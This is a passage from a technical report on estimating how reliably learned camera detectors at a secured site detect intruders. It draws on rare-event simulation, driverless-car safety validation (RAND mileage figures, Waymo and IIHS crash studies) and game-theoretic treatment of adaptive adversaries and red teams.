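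P(F < 10) = P(F < 45) × P(F < 30 | F < 45) × P(F < 18 | F < 30) × P(F < 10 | F < 18)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a much better detector than Eastmere's has a probability of 0.1 for each factor, which makes the product 1 in 10,000. The assessor simulates 3,600 crossings and keeps the 360 or so with fewer than 45 high-scoring frames. The software copies these with small changes, such as to the walker's path or the density of the fog, until there are 3,600 again. It accepts only versions that stay below 45 high-scoring frames, and it accepts them at rates that preserve the natural frequencies of the conditions. The assessor then keeps the crossings with fewer than 30 high-scoring frames and repeats the process.

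The four levels take 14,400 simulated crossings instead of a million. The relative standard error would be 10% if the crossings at each level were independent, but the altered copies resemble their originals, so the assessor would need more crossings to reach that figure. For an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates a sample size of about 100,000, compared with 10 million for simple Monte Carlo.

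Splitting requires a score that shows how close each trial came to failure. Wang and colleagues learn the score from examples of normal cases and failures. They tested their method on a network that misclassified images of handwritten digits, and used very large random samples to find the right answer. The method's average error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of the traditional method. However, the assessor must already have some failures to learn from, and digits are much simpler than surveillance video.

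Using the number of high-scoring frames as the score for Eastmere would leave out the tracking stage. A crossing with 50 high-scoring frames can still be a miss if the software fails to link the boxes. Splitting would discard that crossing at the first level, so the estimate would not include misses of that kind.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable way a system can fail. At each step of a simulation, the search software chooses a small disturbance, such as the loss of a few lidar points in rain, and receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. It receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sequence of disturbances with the highest total reward is the most probable one that causes a failure.

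Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied this to software that detects vehicles with lidar, tracks them and predicts their movement. They took 123 driving scenes recorded in clear weather and added simulated rain. They counted a failure when the software lost a vehicle, misplaced it by more than 2 metres or mispredicted its movement by more than 15 metres. In heavy simulated rain, the search found failures in 51% of the scenes, compared with 25% for random sampling. In lighter rain, the figures were 32% and 22%.

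The 51% is not an estimate of how often the software fails in heavy rain. The search had up to 2,000 iterations per scene, and a longer search might have found more failures in the same software.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving lorries by adding noise to the perceived position of a nearby vehicle as it merged or cut in. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 simulated runs, while adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 95% of 300 runs. A second method, which trains a generative network to produce varied failures, caused collisions in only 3% of its runs, but its noise sequences were far more probable.

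Only the random runs put an upper bound on the failure rate. With no collisions in 2,000 runs, the rate under the assumed noise is below 0.15% at 95% confidence. The searches show that collisions are possible, but not how far below 0.15% the rate is. Warner and colleagues also found that adaptive stress testing tended to produce the same pattern of failure repeatedly, so a long list of failures may represent only one weakness.

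O'Kelly and colleagues object that finding crashes does not show how likely they are. Adaptive stress testing partly answers this because it steers the search toward probable failures. But path analysis needs the total probability of all the sequences that cause a miss, not the probability of one sequence. An assessor can use the failures it finds to choose conditions for real crossings. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of a high PD, because it may not have covered the conditions that cause misses.

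### Errors in the simulation

Running more simulated crossings reduces the statistical error of an estimate but does not correct errors in the simulator. The Koschmieder model, a common way to make synthetic fog, fades each object towards a uniform grey as its distance increases. A person 60 metres away keeps about 17% of their contrast if visibility is 100 metres, but about 11% if it is 80 metres. A modest error in the simulated density could therefore change the miss rate considerably. In its simplest form, the model also leaves out drifting patches of fog and the glow around a floodlight.

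There are few real images to check the simulation against. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that one public set of real foggy scenes has only 101 images. Newer simulators use neural networks to generate entire driving scenes, but *WorldLens* (2025) warns that these scenes can look realistic and still behave unrealistically.

Paired simulations can still show what kind of error to expect. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) compared drone detectors on identical synthetic scenes with and without bad weather. Bad weather increased misses much more than false detections. In snow and fog, which caused the largest increases in misses, the share of detections that were wrong hardly changed. If person detectors behave the same way, fog could lower PD at Eastmere without causing any extra nuisance alarms that would alert operators to the problem.

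A simulation can also leave out a cause of misses. Suppose wet snow covers the lenses of all four sensors for 1 hour in 1,000, and the sensors miss everyone during that hour. The true rate at which all four miss would rise from 5 to 15 in 10,000. If the simulation contained no snow-covered lenses, the estimate would stay at about 5 in 10,000, and its standard error would not reflect the omission.

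Adaptive methods can overlook failures even when the simulation includes them. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a mathematical test with three separate failure regions. One existing method missed the third region as it adjusted its sampling, and its estimate was clearly biased. Drawing a fixed share of the trials from the natural mix of conditions is a partial safeguard. With a share of 20%, every simulated condition keeps some chance of appearing, and no weight can exceed 5. This does not help with conditions missing from the simulator, so the assessor should also look for unfamiliar conditions in the site's own video.

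### How often each condition occurs

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting both require knowing how often each condition occurs. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their accident probability is meaningful only if the distribution of normal traffic can be estimated. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, used data from a large American study of everyday driving. They chose 118 test cases from 55,920 segments of normal driving and 90 crashes, and weighted each case so that the set would match the mix of situations in the full pool.

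Weather records can supply the frequencies of natural conditions at a fixed site. Many weather stations log visibility every hour. For low sun, an engineer can calculate exactly when the sun will be in a camera's view and needs records only for cloud. These frequencies are still estimates. Ten years of records at Eastmere would contain about 175 hours of dense fog, but those hours might come from only 40 separate fogs. The relative standard error of the frequency would then be about 16%, more than the 9% from the simulated crossings.

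The nearest station may also be on higher ground than the site, or further from water. If dense fog is twice as common at Eastmere as at the station, its contribution to the miss rate is twice the estimate. A visibility sensor at the site would help correct for this. The assessor also needs to know how often conditions occur together. Fog is often most common around dawn, so multiplying its yearly frequency by the share of hours around dawn would underestimate how often the two coincide.

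The record of conditions should not depend on the detector. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which examines lidar detectors, assigns weather labels by rules that use none of the detector's output. But it sorts detections by the distance of the detector's box, because a false detection has no real object to measure the distance to. That would not work for misses, since a missed person has no box, so the assessor has to record the person's true distance during the crossing.

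Weather records give the probability of fog at a random hour, but an intruder can choose the hour. In the four-sensor example, all four sensors miss about 5 intruders in 10,000 on average over the year, but 1 in 5 in dense fog. For an intruder who waits for fog, the yearly average understates the probability of a miss by a factor of 400. No records show how often an adversary would wait, which route they would take or how they would move, so an assessor cannot weight those choices by frequency and has to handle them another way.

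## What driverless-car validation offers as a precedent

For more than a decade, developers of driverless cars have faced a problem much like the assessor's. Their vehicles use trained software to find people, any update can change how that software behaves, and the worst failures are too rare to measure in a short trial. The public also expects proof. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) notes that two crashes reduced public confidence and shut down the programmes responsible for the cars. In 2018, a test car run by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian. In 2023, a car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

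The industry now combines mileage with formal standards, simulation and crash reports. Some of these methods work better for a fixed camera than for a car, while others depend on evidence that a secured site will never have.

### The mileage argument

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The report treated each mile as a trial that ends with or without a death, so its calculation is the no-miss rule with miles in place of crossings and the probability of a mile without a death in place of PD. At the human fatality rate, that probability is 0.9999999891, and the rule requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence.

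The choice of a mile as the unit makes no difference. Counting half-miles would double the number of trials and halve the chance of a death in each, so the distance would stay the same. In 275 million miles, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three deaths on average and a 5% chance of none. A sensor with a PD of 0.90 would likewise have about three misses on average in 29 crossings. Less serious failures are more common, so they take far fewer miles:

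| Failure | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. One death would raise the required distance to 435 million miles, just as one miss raises the required number of crossings from 29 to 46. Even a fleet with half the human fatality rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

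Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take even longer, because it requires observing about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human fatality rate, the same 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving alone.

The arithmetic of driverless-car validation also applies to sensors, but most of the pessimism about testing does not, because the NRC's design goal permits one miss in ten and testers can stage a crossing whenever they like without hurting anyone. The amount of testing becomes a problem, as it does for cars, only when an assessor wants direct evidence of a very small probability. To show that all the sensors on a path miss the same intruder no more than 1 time in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 crossings of the whole path without a joint miss.

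The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same during the test, as software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a quote in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo, which has one of the largest driverless fleets, has reported driving 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles would take 69 weeks, so a fleet of that size with yearly software updates would never finish if each update restarted the count.

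### What driverless fleets have shown since 2016

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. This is almost exactly the RAND figure, but distance alone does not pass the RAND test. The test also requires that nobody died, and Waymo's software has changed many times over those miles.

The benchmark is also open to question because it is a national average that includes motorways and motorcycles, and it changes from year to year. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At 1.4, the requirement would be 214 million miles instead of 275 million. Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average, and with data up to March 2026 it still considered its mileage too small to report a separate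 result for fatal crashes.

For more common outcomes, the evidence is much stronger. In 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo counted about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with about 50 predicted by its benchmark for local human drivers. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent than the benchmark. Waymo produced these figures itself, but it used public crash reports and a method that its researchers have published in peer-reviewed papers. The latest paper, from 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that its largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

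Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, provide an independent check. They released their study in July 2026, after submitting it to a journal. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called the result a key milestone for earning public trust.

Counting the crashes took a lot of judgement. Companies have to report even trivial contacts involving driverless cars, while human drivers often report nothing. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, excluded about a quarter, and read the descriptions of the remaining 736. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

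Those 64 crashes happened in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

None of Waymo's crashes in this period was fatal, but this is very weak evidence about its rate of fatal crashes. The human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would have 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and would have none 33% of the time.

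The overall reduction also conceals differences between cities:

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 3% higher, from two crashes |

More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage in that city still gives a reduction of 67%, so the mix of cities does not explain the result. The mix of roads is harder to rule out. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes the mileage by speed limit needed to correct for this.

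Analysts are also concerned that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Teoh and colleagues add that about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure, and that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo's own injury comparison also relies on an estimate that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the 82% reduction it reports would be about 73%.

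Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. In that study, injury claims were 92% less frequent than for all human drivers and 90% less frequent than for drivers of the newest cars.

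Studies using several imperfect methods have all found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the roads where they operate. Teoh and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for other companies or new cities. An assessor should treat a supplier's record at other sites with the same caution.

### Operating domains and hazards without a fault

A developer declares an operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as streets, speeds and weather, in which the car may drive itself. Waymo's domain for driverless trips excluded motorways during the period Teoh and colleagues studied, so they removed motorway driving from the human data too.

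The test conditions in a sensor specification serve the same purpose. But an operator can keep a car off the road when it snows, while the perimeter at Eastmere still needs protection in fog.

Even inside its domain, a car can cause harm when nothing has broken. For example, its camera may work perfectly while its software fails to recognise a person in a wheelchair. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers these hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers who use it classify situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They try to remove or restrict the known hazards and to find as many of the unknown ones as they can.

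This way of thinking suits a learned detector well. If the yard camera at Eastmere misses crawling intruders on wet nights, no part is faulty, and a technician who walks through the zone on a dry morning will find everything working. The assessor can keep a list of known weak conditions, with a remedy for each, and reserve part of the trial for finding others.

The misses already found give some idea of how many causes remain. Suppose the trials at Eastmere produce 20 misses, which the assessor sorts into seven causes, three of which occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next miss will have a new cause is the number of causes seen once divided by the number of misses, which here is 3/20, or 15%. This holds only if testing continues with the same mix of conditions, and it depends on how finely the assessor divides the causes.

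Developers also keep scenario libraries, which are collections of traffic situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. Each scenario includes ranges for details like speed, distance and light. Engineers can run each new version of the software through the whole library, usually in simulation, to check that it still handles the situations earlier versions handled.

A site could build a small library of scenarios from its own recorded crossings and add every miss it finds. However, the share of scenarios a detector passes is not its PD, because difficult cases are much more common in the library than in ordinary operation.

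### Safety cases

None of this evidence is sufficient alone, so developers combine it in a safety case. This is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release a version of its software, and later checks that decision against the crash statistics.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover and calls for an independent assessment of that case. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including how developers choose training data, test the trained software and monitor it in use. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Neither document sets a number of miles that would prove a car safe.

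A safety case is useful for a sensor because it shows the assumptions needed to infer a PD from a test result. At Eastmere, one claim might be that the yard camera detects at least 90% of walkers on rainy nights. The evidence could be 60 detections in 60 crossings. The safety case would also need an argument that those crossings represent other rainy nights, and a reviewer would look for reasons they might not. If all 60 took place on one night with two walkers, the evidence would not support the claim, even though the test record is accurate.

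The people who write the case usually want the product approved, so they may collect evidence that supports each claim and overlook evidence against it. A site can reduce this risk by asking someone independent of the supplier to write down, before the trial, which results would disprove each claim.

### Running new software silently

Before releasing an update, a developer can run it in a car alongside the current version, a practice often called shadow mode. Both versions receive the same sensor data, but only the current one controls the car. Engineers then compare the update's decisions with the current version's.

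For a car, the comparison between the two versions soon stops being valid. If the new version would have braked and the current one did not, the data from the next few seconds show the results of not braking, and nobody can observe how other drivers would have reacted to the braking. A fixed camera hardly has this problem, because the detector's decisions do not change what the camera records, at least until guards respond to an alarm. The new version's alarms are therefore almost the same as those it would have raised in service, provided the server can run both versions without skipping frames.

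Suppose Eastmere runs two versions for 30 days, during which guards on patrol cross the zone 600 times:

| | New version detects | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Current version detects | 560 | 12 |
| Current version misses | 18 | 10 |

The new version detects 578 patrols and the current one 572. Only the 30 patrols on which they disagree help show which is better, and the new version detects 18 of them. If the two were equally good and the patrols independent, the new version would detect at least 18 of those 30 about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

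The ten patrols that both versions missed would not appear in any log that the detectors produce, including a log of disagreements. The assessor knows about them only because the guards recorded their patrols separately. Silent running is therefore a good way to compare versions and measure nuisance alarms, but the site still needs test crossings before it relies on an update.

### Crash reports and approval rules

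Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes in which a car's automation was active within 30 seconds of the impact. The resulting database made the IIHS study possible, but Teoh and colleagues found serious flaws in it. Some crashes have several records, and companies have removed important details from many descriptions. The reporting threshold also rose in June 2025, so a drop in reports after that date would not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

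Companies also do not have to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but most others release little or nothing, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the rates. If one type falls proportionally more than crashes overall, its share of the total falls. The method covers every company that reports, but it cannot show which is safer.

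Sites that use the same detector could share reports of missed test crossings in a similar way, as far as security rules allow. Each report would need the software hash, the conditions and the number of crossings attempted, since 12 misses on rainy nights could come from 20 crossings or 2,000.

Other governments require approval before a car goes into service. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, was the first binding international rule for this kind of automation and initially covered slow driving in a motorway lane. Approval involves track and road tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes. The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles also require manufacturers to report on safety after approval. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter comparison than the average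 driver used in the American studies.

Manufacturers can obtain one approval for thousands of identical cars. An equivalent approval for a learned detector could cover its software, training data and behaviour on a standard set of recordings, which would save each site some work. Each site would still need its own test crossings, because the scene also affects PD.

### Perception scores and safe driving

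Developers measure perception, the part of the software that finds and identifies objects, separately from driving. They score perception against labelled recordings, often with average precision, and judge driving by crashes, near misses and broken traffic rules. A good perception score does not guarantee safe driving, because average precision can give a parked car 80 metres away as much weight as a child stepping off the kerb.

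In the 2018 Uber crash, the car's software detected an object in nearly all the relevant data but failed to predict that the pedestrian would walk in front of the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had registered her more than five seconds before the impact. But it kept changing its classification of her, including to a vehicle and a bicycle, and each time it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

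*TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, by giving it the exact position of every simulated vehicle and the state of every traffic light. In about 6,000 simulated runs, the system crashed roughly once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The exact ratio depends on how realistic the simulated traffic was, but errors in perception could not have caused the crashes.

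After perception, a perimeter sensor's software does not have to predict traffic or steer, so frame-by-frame scores probably predict PD better than they predict crashes. But the Uber software failed to link successive detections of the same person, which the yard camera's software also has to do.

### Why a site cannot learn from real intrusions

Waymo's cars meet pedestrians, cyclists and careless drivers every day, so ordinary operation constantly produces evidence. A secured site has almost no real intrusions. If Eastmere had one every ten years, it would take 290 years to collect the 29 intrusions needed to show a PD of 0.90, even if the sensor detected them all. Guards and contractors cross the zone far more often, but they have no reason to crawl or hide as an intruder might.

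An estimate based on the few real intrusions would also be biased. A crash normally leaves damage and at least one person who knows about it. If a sensor misses an intruder who takes nothing and leaves no trace, the site may never find out. Suppose eight intruders cross a zone over many years, the sensor detects six, and nobody discovers the other two. The site would record six detections and no misses, and further years of records would not correct the error. Road researchers can use surveys and insurance claims to estimate how many crashes go unreported, but no comparable source exists for undetected intruders.

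Test crossings solve both problems, because the testers know when each one took place and can make as many as they need. The assessor is better off here than a car developer, who cannot stage fatal crashes. The disadvantage is that the testers also choose the mix of crossings, whereas a car in ordinary service meets each hazard as often as it naturally occurs.

Those natural frequencies make a crash rate per mile meaningful. Other road users do not usually want a collision, and many brake or swerve to prevent one. They also do not look for the street where a car's software performs worst. If they did, Waymo's average reduction of 68% would be of little use to its passengers, who would need to know how the cars performed on that street.

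## Testing against an adversary who chooses the conditions

The yard camera at Eastmere has an average PD of 96% over the year's weather, but an intruder who waits for a rainy night faces a PD of only 80%.

### Average PD and worst-case PD

Call each combination of movement, clothing, route, weather and light a tactic, t. Let PD(t) be the probability that the sensor alarms on an intruder who uses tactic t, and w(t) the share of intruders who use it. Then:

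Average PD = Σ w(t) × PD(t), summed over all tactics

Worst-case PD = the lowest PD(t) of any tactic within the defined threat

No records show how often an adversary will choose each tactic, so an analyst who averages PD across tactics has to assume the weights. If a third of the test crossings are crawls, an analyst who uses the unweighted detection rate is assuming that a third of intruders crawl. An adversary who knows which tactic the sensor is least likely to detect, and can use it, gives that tactic a weight of 1, so the PD for that tactic applies instead of the average.

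The worst case depends on what the threat definition allows, including how long the adversary can wait. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who acts only on days when the chance of success reaches a chosen level. A patient attacker sets the level high, waits longer and succeeds more often. The probability of success therefore has no single value until the analyst specifies the attacker's patience. The results from Eastmere show the effect:

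| When the intruder is willing to cross | Share of the year | PD |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 100% | 0.96 |
| On any night | 45% | 0.92 |
| On rainy nights only | 10% | 0.80 |

Dense fog is a more extreme case. Eastmere has about four separate fogs a year, so an adversary would wait three months on average for one. If the defined threat is a group that must act within a given week, it has only about a 7% chance of getting fog. The assessor should therefore ask the authority that defines the threat how long the adversary could wait.

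A measured worst case is subject to two errors in opposite directions. Testers can try only some of the feasible tactics, so the true minimum may be lower than the minimum among those they tried. But the lowest measured result is also partly due to chance. Suppose testers make 30 crossings with each of 18 tactics, all with a true PD of 0.95. The worst of the 18 will have about four misses on average, a detection rate of 87%. Testers can reduce this second error by repeating the worst few tactics with new crossings and using only the new results. More crossings with the same 18 tactics would not reduce the first error.

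### What the adversary knows

Few adversaries know exactly which tactic is weakest. Suppose the PDs of the feasible tactics are spread evenly between 0.80 and 1.00. An intruder who picks a tactic blindly faces an average PD of 0.90. One who can accurately compare m randomly chosen tactics beforehand, and then uses the best, faces an average PD of

0.80 + 0.20 / (m + 1)

The detection probability is 0.84 after the adversary compares four tactics and 0.81 after the adversary compares 19. Most of the benefit of rehearsal comes early, because no tactic is much worse for the sensor than the others.

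A learned detector may instead perform well against nearly every tactic and very poorly against a few. If 1 tactic in 100 has a PD of 0.10 and the rest have 0.95, an adversary who picks blindly faces an average PD of 0.94. An adversary who compares 19 tactics has a 17% chance of finding one with the low PD, and one who compares 100 has a 63% chance. Whether the camera is a strong or a weak layer then depends mostly on how many tactics the adversary can test beforehand.

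Test records, recorded crossings, thresholds and the model's weights would all help an adversary find a gap, so the site needs to protect them like other sensitive security information. Under the IAEA's 2022 draft, an evaluation should also consider insiders, acting alone or with outsiders, and an insider may know which test crossings the camera missed. Changing the weights can make an adversary's earlier rehearsals less useful, but it also makes the site's own test results less useful.

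### When the site varies its settings

So far, the adversary has chosen a tactic against a fixed sensor. If the site can also change its settings, the problem becomes a game in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. Suppose the detector at Eastmere has two settings, both with an acceptable nuisance alarm rate, and the threat includes two tactics:

| | PD against tactic 1 | PD against tactic 2 |
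|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Setting B | 0.75 | 0.85 |

If the site uses a fixed setting, B is the best choice, with a worst-case PD of 0.75. If the site instead switches at random, using setting A a quarter of the time and B the rest, PD is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.80 against tactic 1 and 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.80 against tactic 2. The adversary gains nothing by preferring either tactic, and no other mix of settings guarantees the site a higher PD. Game theorists call this guaranteed PD the value of the game.

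The improvement from 0.75 to 0.80 depends on secrecy. If the adversary could tell which setting was in use, they would choose tactic 2 against A and tactic 1 against B, and PD would fall to 0.725. The site would then do better to use B all the time. Switching settings on a fixed schedule would have the same weakness, because an adversary could learn the schedule.

Random switching also requires more testing. The assessor needs a PD for each of the four combinations of setting and tactic, and an adversary might find a third tactic that works against both settings. For a learned detector, switching between two thresholds on the same weights may not help, because a person's score is the same at both. Lowering the threshold cannot reduce PD against either tactic, so the pattern in the table would require settings that differ in another way, such as two sets of weights trained on different data.

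### Can a probability describe an opponent who adapts?

One answer is that PD is the probability of an alarm under given conditions, such as someone crawling through the zone on a rainy night, and was never meant to predict whether an adversary would choose them. That question belongs to the threat definition. *Gathering Performance Data*, a 2010 training module from Sandia National Laboratories, advises a conservative approach that assumes a skilful and cautious adversary, and the IAEA's draft includes simulated attacks by skilled testers among its methods. On this view, an adaptive adversary is a reason to choose the test conditions carefully but does not change what PD means.

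This argument is strong when the sensor is a microwave link, because an engineer can work out from the physics which tactics to test. For a learned detector, a description such as "crawling on a rainy night" may cover many variations with very different PDs. Suppose the detector always misses 5% of those variations and always detects the rest. Testers who try 29 variations at random will see no misses 23% of the time, and they may then report that the PD for crawling on a rainy night is at least 0.90. That is true of the average over the variations. It is not a worst-case PD, although it looks like one, because an adversary can choose among the variations within a description as well as between descriptions.

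Analysts who set priorities for protecting American infrastructure often multiplied three numbers: the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the damage it would do (consequence). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that this formula can undermine the allocation of resources. One problem, which Brown and Cox also mention, is that the formula ignores dependence between its factors. At Eastmere, the chance of missing a crossing is 4% on average and 20% on a rainy night. If the only likely intruder waits for rain, multiplying the attack probability by the average miss rate would understate the risk by a factor of about five.

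Brown and Cox add that the attacker may learn something before acting. In their main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts the deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. If the attacker simply chooses B, heavy protection against B saves 540,000 lives on average, and light protection against both saves 480,000.

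Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would succeed. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker carries out B. Otherwise, the attacker switches to A. Heavy protection against B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but light protection against both now saves 576,000. Light protection against both is therefore now the better defence, even though the defender has no new information.

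In this example, the probability of attack A is 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on what the attacker can research. Brown and Cox call this range of possibilities an uncertainty set, and recommend the defence with the best worst-case expected result across the set. They also warn that an assessment can make its own predictions wrong. If analysts rank five attacks by likelihood, and the attacker sees the ranking and avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, those two attacks will never happen.

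Brown and Cox's criticism applies to forecasts of what the adversary will do. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasts as evidence that experts predict opponents' behaviour poorly. An adversary who reads the test report may choose a different tactic, but reading it does not change a camera's probability of detection (PD) against a particular tactic. The criticism is therefore compatible with measuring PD, but it counts against averaging PD over tactics with guessed weights.

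Brown and Cox were replying to a 2010 article by Ezell and colleagues, who defended probabilistic methods. Ezell and colleagues held that every probability depends on the analyst's current knowledge, whether it concerns an attack or an engineering failure. An analyst who takes this view can treat the adversary's knowledge as one more uncertain quantity. Suppose Eastmere's camera has a PD of 0.95 against ordinary tactics and 0.30 against one unusual tactic, and π is the probability that the intruder knows about the unusual one and uses it. Then:

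PD = 0.95(1 − π) + 0.30π = 0.95 − 0.65π

PD is 0.885 if π is 0.1, and 0.625 if π is 0.5. No test at Eastmere can measure π, but the assessor can work backwards from the PD the site needs. If that is at least 0.80, π must be no higher than 0.23. The authority that defines the threat may be able to judge whether a π that low is believable, even if it could not give an exact value.

The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, for example with decision trees or game trees. They object to analysts who skip this step and assign the attack a probability directly. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* reported that Cox had already proposed an alternative in 2008, a two-level model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses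 a defence accordingly. The game with two settings uses the same reasoning.

All these approaches are difficult to apply to a learned detector because its most worrying weakness may be one that no tester has thought of. The calculation with π requires a known weakness, and the two-level model requires a list of the attacker's options. Taking the worst case over every imaginable tactic does not help, because the detection probability might then be zero for every learned detector on the market, leaving the assessor no basis for choosing between them.

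An assessor can report the average PD for a stated mix of conditions and the lowest PD found among the tested tactics, with a description of how hard the testers searched for a lower one. The assessor should label the second figure "lowest PD found", because "worst-case PD" would imply that the search was complete.

### What a red team can establish

A red team is a group of testers who play the adversary, choosing each attempt based on the earlier ones rather than following a plan as testers in an ordinary trial do. Sandia's 2010 module describes a stage of performance testing that lasts 3 to 12 months and includes checking that a product has low vulnerability to defeat when tested against the design basis threat. A product should complete this stage before trials under site conditions. That timetable suits hardware that stays the same for years, but a supplier who issued new weights every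 three months would replace the software before a 12-month test ended.

A single miss shows that a red-team member's tactic can work, whatever the planned trials found, but not that it usually works. A sensor with a PD of 0.95 against every tactic would still miss two of 40 attempts on average. The team should therefore repeat the tactic several times and exclude the first miss from the count, because that miss is why they chose the tactic. If the sensor also misses all five of five new attempts, its PD against this tactic is below 0.45 at 95% confidence.

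Unsuccessful attempts are much harder to interpret. Suppose a red team makes 40 different attempts and the sensor detects them all. The no-miss formula gives a lower bound of 0.93, but it assumes that the attempts are a random sample of what an adversary would do, when they are a sample of what this team thought of. Even if the team had chosen at random, the bound would not apply to the worst case. Suppose there are 1,000 feasible tactics, and the sensor always misses five of them and always detects the rest. A team that tried 40 at random would have about an 80% chance of finding none of the five. The bound of 0.93 would be correct for the average PD, which is 0.995, but the worst-case PD would be zero.

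Combining all the attempts in one success rate can also reverse the order of the weaknesses. Brown and Cox give an invented history of attacks in which attack A succeeded 46% of the time and attack B only 11%. Dividing the attackers by skill gives the opposite result:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
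| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B is about twice as likely to succeed for either group, but it looks weak in the totals because almost everyone who tried it was an ordinary attacker. The same could happen in a red team whose best testers spend most of their time on one idea, so the log should record who made each attempt.

The assessor can measure how good the team is at finding weaknesses by first having it search an old version of the detector that has ten known weaknesses, without telling the team what they are. If the team finds eight, the assessor can roughly estimate that it would find a similar weakness 80% of the time. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the new version has one serious weakness. If the team searches the new version and finds nothing, that probability falls to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17%. If the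 team had found only 30% of the known weaknesses, the probability would fall only to about 41%.

These figures are probably optimistic, because they cover only weaknesses that somebody has already found. But they help a reader judge a report of "no vulnerabilities found", which could otherwise mean either that the detector is good or that the search was poor.

### Estimating how many weaknesses remain

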